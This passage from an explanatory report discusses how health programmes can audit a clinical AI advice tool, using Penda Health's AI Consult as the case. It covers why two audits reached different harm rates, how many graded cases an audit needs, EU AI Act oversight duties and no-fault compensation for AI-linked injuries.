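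Staff can also test the tool by entering invented patients for whom doctors have already agreed on the right advice. If they enter the same 50 cases every month and after every software update, a drop in the score is a sign that the tool has changed. Agweyu and colleagues warn that companies often update commercial models and that any AI tool's performance can drift. Staff can also use invented cases to test workers by showing them some deliberately wrong advice, but they should do this in a practice session, not in a consultation with a real patient.

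Patients' outcomes are the most important measure but take the longest to assess, since only a very large trial could detect a modest benefit. It is still worthwhile to check individual patients' later records and any incident reports, as Penda's quality team did for each harmful reply in the record review.

An organisation can tell whether workers are using the tool well only if it tracks separately how often they follow right and wrong advice. Suppose reviewers grade 300 recommendations and find that 280 are right and 20 are wrong. If workers followed 210 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones, they followed 75% of each, so they were not telling right advice from wrong. After a change to the screen, they follow 196 of the right ones (70%) and 5 of the wrong ones (25%). A manager who looks only at overall use will see it fall from 75% to 67% and may conclude that the change failed, although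 workers now reject 75% of the wrong advice instead of 25%.

Estimates of how often workers follow wrong advice will usually be uncertain, because good tools rarely give it. If 3% of recommendations are wrong, a sample of 300 contains about nine wrong ones. If workers followed five of those nine, the true rate could be from about 21% to 86%. Practice sessions with planted errors provide a usable estimate sooner.

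### How could one audit find no harm and another find 7.8%?

Penda's experience shows how much an audit's findings depend on how it is done. Soon after Penda launched the first version of AI Consult, its quality team reviewed 100 randomly selected cases. Korom and colleagues report that the team gave 64 replies the top score of 5, 21 a score of 4 and 14 a neutral score of 3. One case had too few notes to grade. The team found none of the 99 graded replies unsafe, but the later panel judged that 7.8% of replies contained a potentially harmful recommendation.

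Bad luck is a very unlikely explanation for the difference. If 7.8% of replies were harmful, each reply had a 92.2% chance of being safe. The chance that 99 in a row were safe is:

> 0.922⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0003, or about 3 in 10,000

Both reviews covered the first version of the tool, so the 2025 redesign cannot explain the gap. The tool may still have differed between the two reviews. Obong'o and colleagues report only one change during the period they studied, an extra prompt in September 2024. But the panel reviewed replies from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, three months after Penda launched the tool. Korom and colleagues do not state which model produced the replies in the early audit, and it may have been an older one. The panel also looked only at the longest type of reply, which has more room for a bad recommendation.

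The two groups also judged the replies differently. Penda's team gave each reply a single score from 1, for actively harmful, to 5, for outstanding. A reply with six good suggestions and one unsuitable drug could reasonably get a 4. The panel counted a reply as harmful if it contained any harmful recommendation, even if the rest was excellent. It also counted omissions, and found that 37 of the 115 harmful replies had left out a critical possible diagnosis.

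The gap is much less surprising if Penda's team would have marked only the serious problems as harmful. The panel found major safety concerns in 37 replies (2.5%). At that rate, a sample of 99 replies would contain none about 8% of the time. The 2.5% also depends on who was grading. One doctor reported 10 of the 37 major concerns. Each doctor reviewed at most 120 cases, so that doctor found major concerns at least four times as often as the others did on average.

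Who did the grading may also have mattered. The team responsible for the tool did the first audit. For the second, Penda recruited 30 outside doctors, gave them half a day's training and tested them on 30 practice cases. A second doctor independently graded a tenth of the records. These precautions make the panel's result more credible, but they do not establish 7.8% as the true rate of harm, because many of the major concerns were judgement calls. Penda could find out how much the criteria matter by having the panel's doctors grade the 99 old cases.

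The panel's question is better for an organisation that wants to protect patients, because a worker may act on the one bad suggestion in an otherwise good reply. Reviewers should also record how serious each problem is and whether the tool recommended something harmful or failed to catch the worker's mistake. These errors may need different fixes, such as correcting the tool's instructions if it recommended a wrong drug, or adding a fixed list of danger signs if it missed a diagnosis.

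### How many cases are enough?

An audit can find no harmful advice even when the tool sometimes gives it. If reviewers find none in n random cases, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. This is called the rule of three, and it works because at a rate of 3 ÷ n, the chance of n safe cases in a row is about 5%.

Penda's 99 clean cases were therefore compatible with a harmful-reply rate of up to 3%. Officers used the tool in 36,670 visits between July and September 2024, so a 3% rate would have meant about 1,100 harmful replies. The next table shows how many clean cases a programme needs for stricter limits and what grading them would cost, assuming the $9.17 per assessment that Rutunda and colleagues paid their graders.

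| Rate to rule out | Random cases needed, all of them clean | Cost of one review each |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100 | $917 |
| 1% | 300 | $2,751 |
| 0.5% | 600 | $5,502 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $27,510 |

Many programmes can afford to review 300 answers, but not every answer the tool gives. If one of the 300 is harmful, however, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers rises from 1% to about 1.6%, and the programme must review more answers to rule out a rate of 1%.

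The rule applies to each group of patients separately. The panel found no harmful replies for the 14 patients aged 60 or over, but with so few cases, the true rate of harmful replies for this age group could be as high as 20%, well above the average for all ages. A programme concerned about newborns or about one language should therefore review extra cases from that group and leave them out of the overall average, because they would distort it.

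### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight. It will cover many tools of the kind that European job centres and hospitals use, but it does not bind a clinic in Nairobi or a health department in Rajasthan. *Article 14*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much.

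The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of organisations that use such systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. If they have reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, they must stop using it and inform the authorities.

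These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the timetable in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The 2026 regulation also weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding.

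The Act assumes competence that many frontline workers lack, but it does not require the overseer to be the frontline worker. A hospital could assign the job to a senior doctor or an audit team, which is close to what Green proposes. However, organisations may meet the requirement only on paper. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies often point to an organisational chart as if it were enough. Article 26 does not require them to grade a random sample of advice or test whether overseers catch mistakes. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection.

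The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance is closer to what a small clinic needs, though it is not binding. Agweyu and colleagues cite it as calling for safeguards such as local evaluations in real conditions before large-scale use. Kenya's 2019 data protection law, Green notes, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Read literally, this restriction would not affect AI Consult, because an officer makes every decision, even if she only accepts the model's suggestion. Penda got approval for its 2025 study from the health ministry, the Digital Health Agency, Nairobi County and an ethics committee, but approval of a study does not itself create a duty to keep monitoring the tool afterwards. Agweyu and colleagues doubt that developers and health services will do that monitoring unless regulators require it.

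### Who should pay for a mistake the worker could not see?

Fear of blame leads some staff to follow advice they doubt, and negligence law can also penalise those who follow advice in good faith. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department. Under her department's guideline, she should use an AI system that is more accurate than the average heart specialist. The system gives a 76% chance that her patient has condition A, so she treats him for it. He turns out to have a rare condition for which that treatment is very risky.

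Under the usual principles, the doctor is negligent if an emergency specialist would have made the right decision. Yet she followed instructions and had good reason to trust the system. If its 76% confidence is well calibrated, even a sensible doctor who follows such advice will get the diagnosis wrong in about a quarter of these cases. The patient is also badly placed, because he has to work out whether to sue the hospital or the developer and then prove that one of them was at fault.

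Holm and colleagues think no-fault compensation would suit such cases better. New Zealand has had such a scheme since 1974. Injured patients cannot sue for damages, but they receive payments if the injury was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment. Claims staff gather the evidence, and the money comes from taxes and a levy on earnings. Health workers should also find it easier to report mistakes because nobody has to prove fault. An organisation that audits its tool needs those reports.

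Cost is the most common reason these schemes are rejected. More patients qualify under them, and when New Zealand stopped requiring proof of medical error in 2005, both access to compensation and spending rose. Holm and colleagues draw their examples mainly from rich countries. A health service that cannot keep its clinics stocked with medicines would struggle to finance a compensation fund, but it could start with one limited to injuries linked to an AI tool it had told its workers to use.

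Critics also argue that people take less care when nobody is held liable. This concern applies more to the developer and the health service, which could have found the mistake by testing, than to a worker who could not have noticed it even under threat of a lawsuit. A fund could still give them a reason to take care by charging more for tools that lead to more claims and refusing to cover any programme that does not audit its tool.
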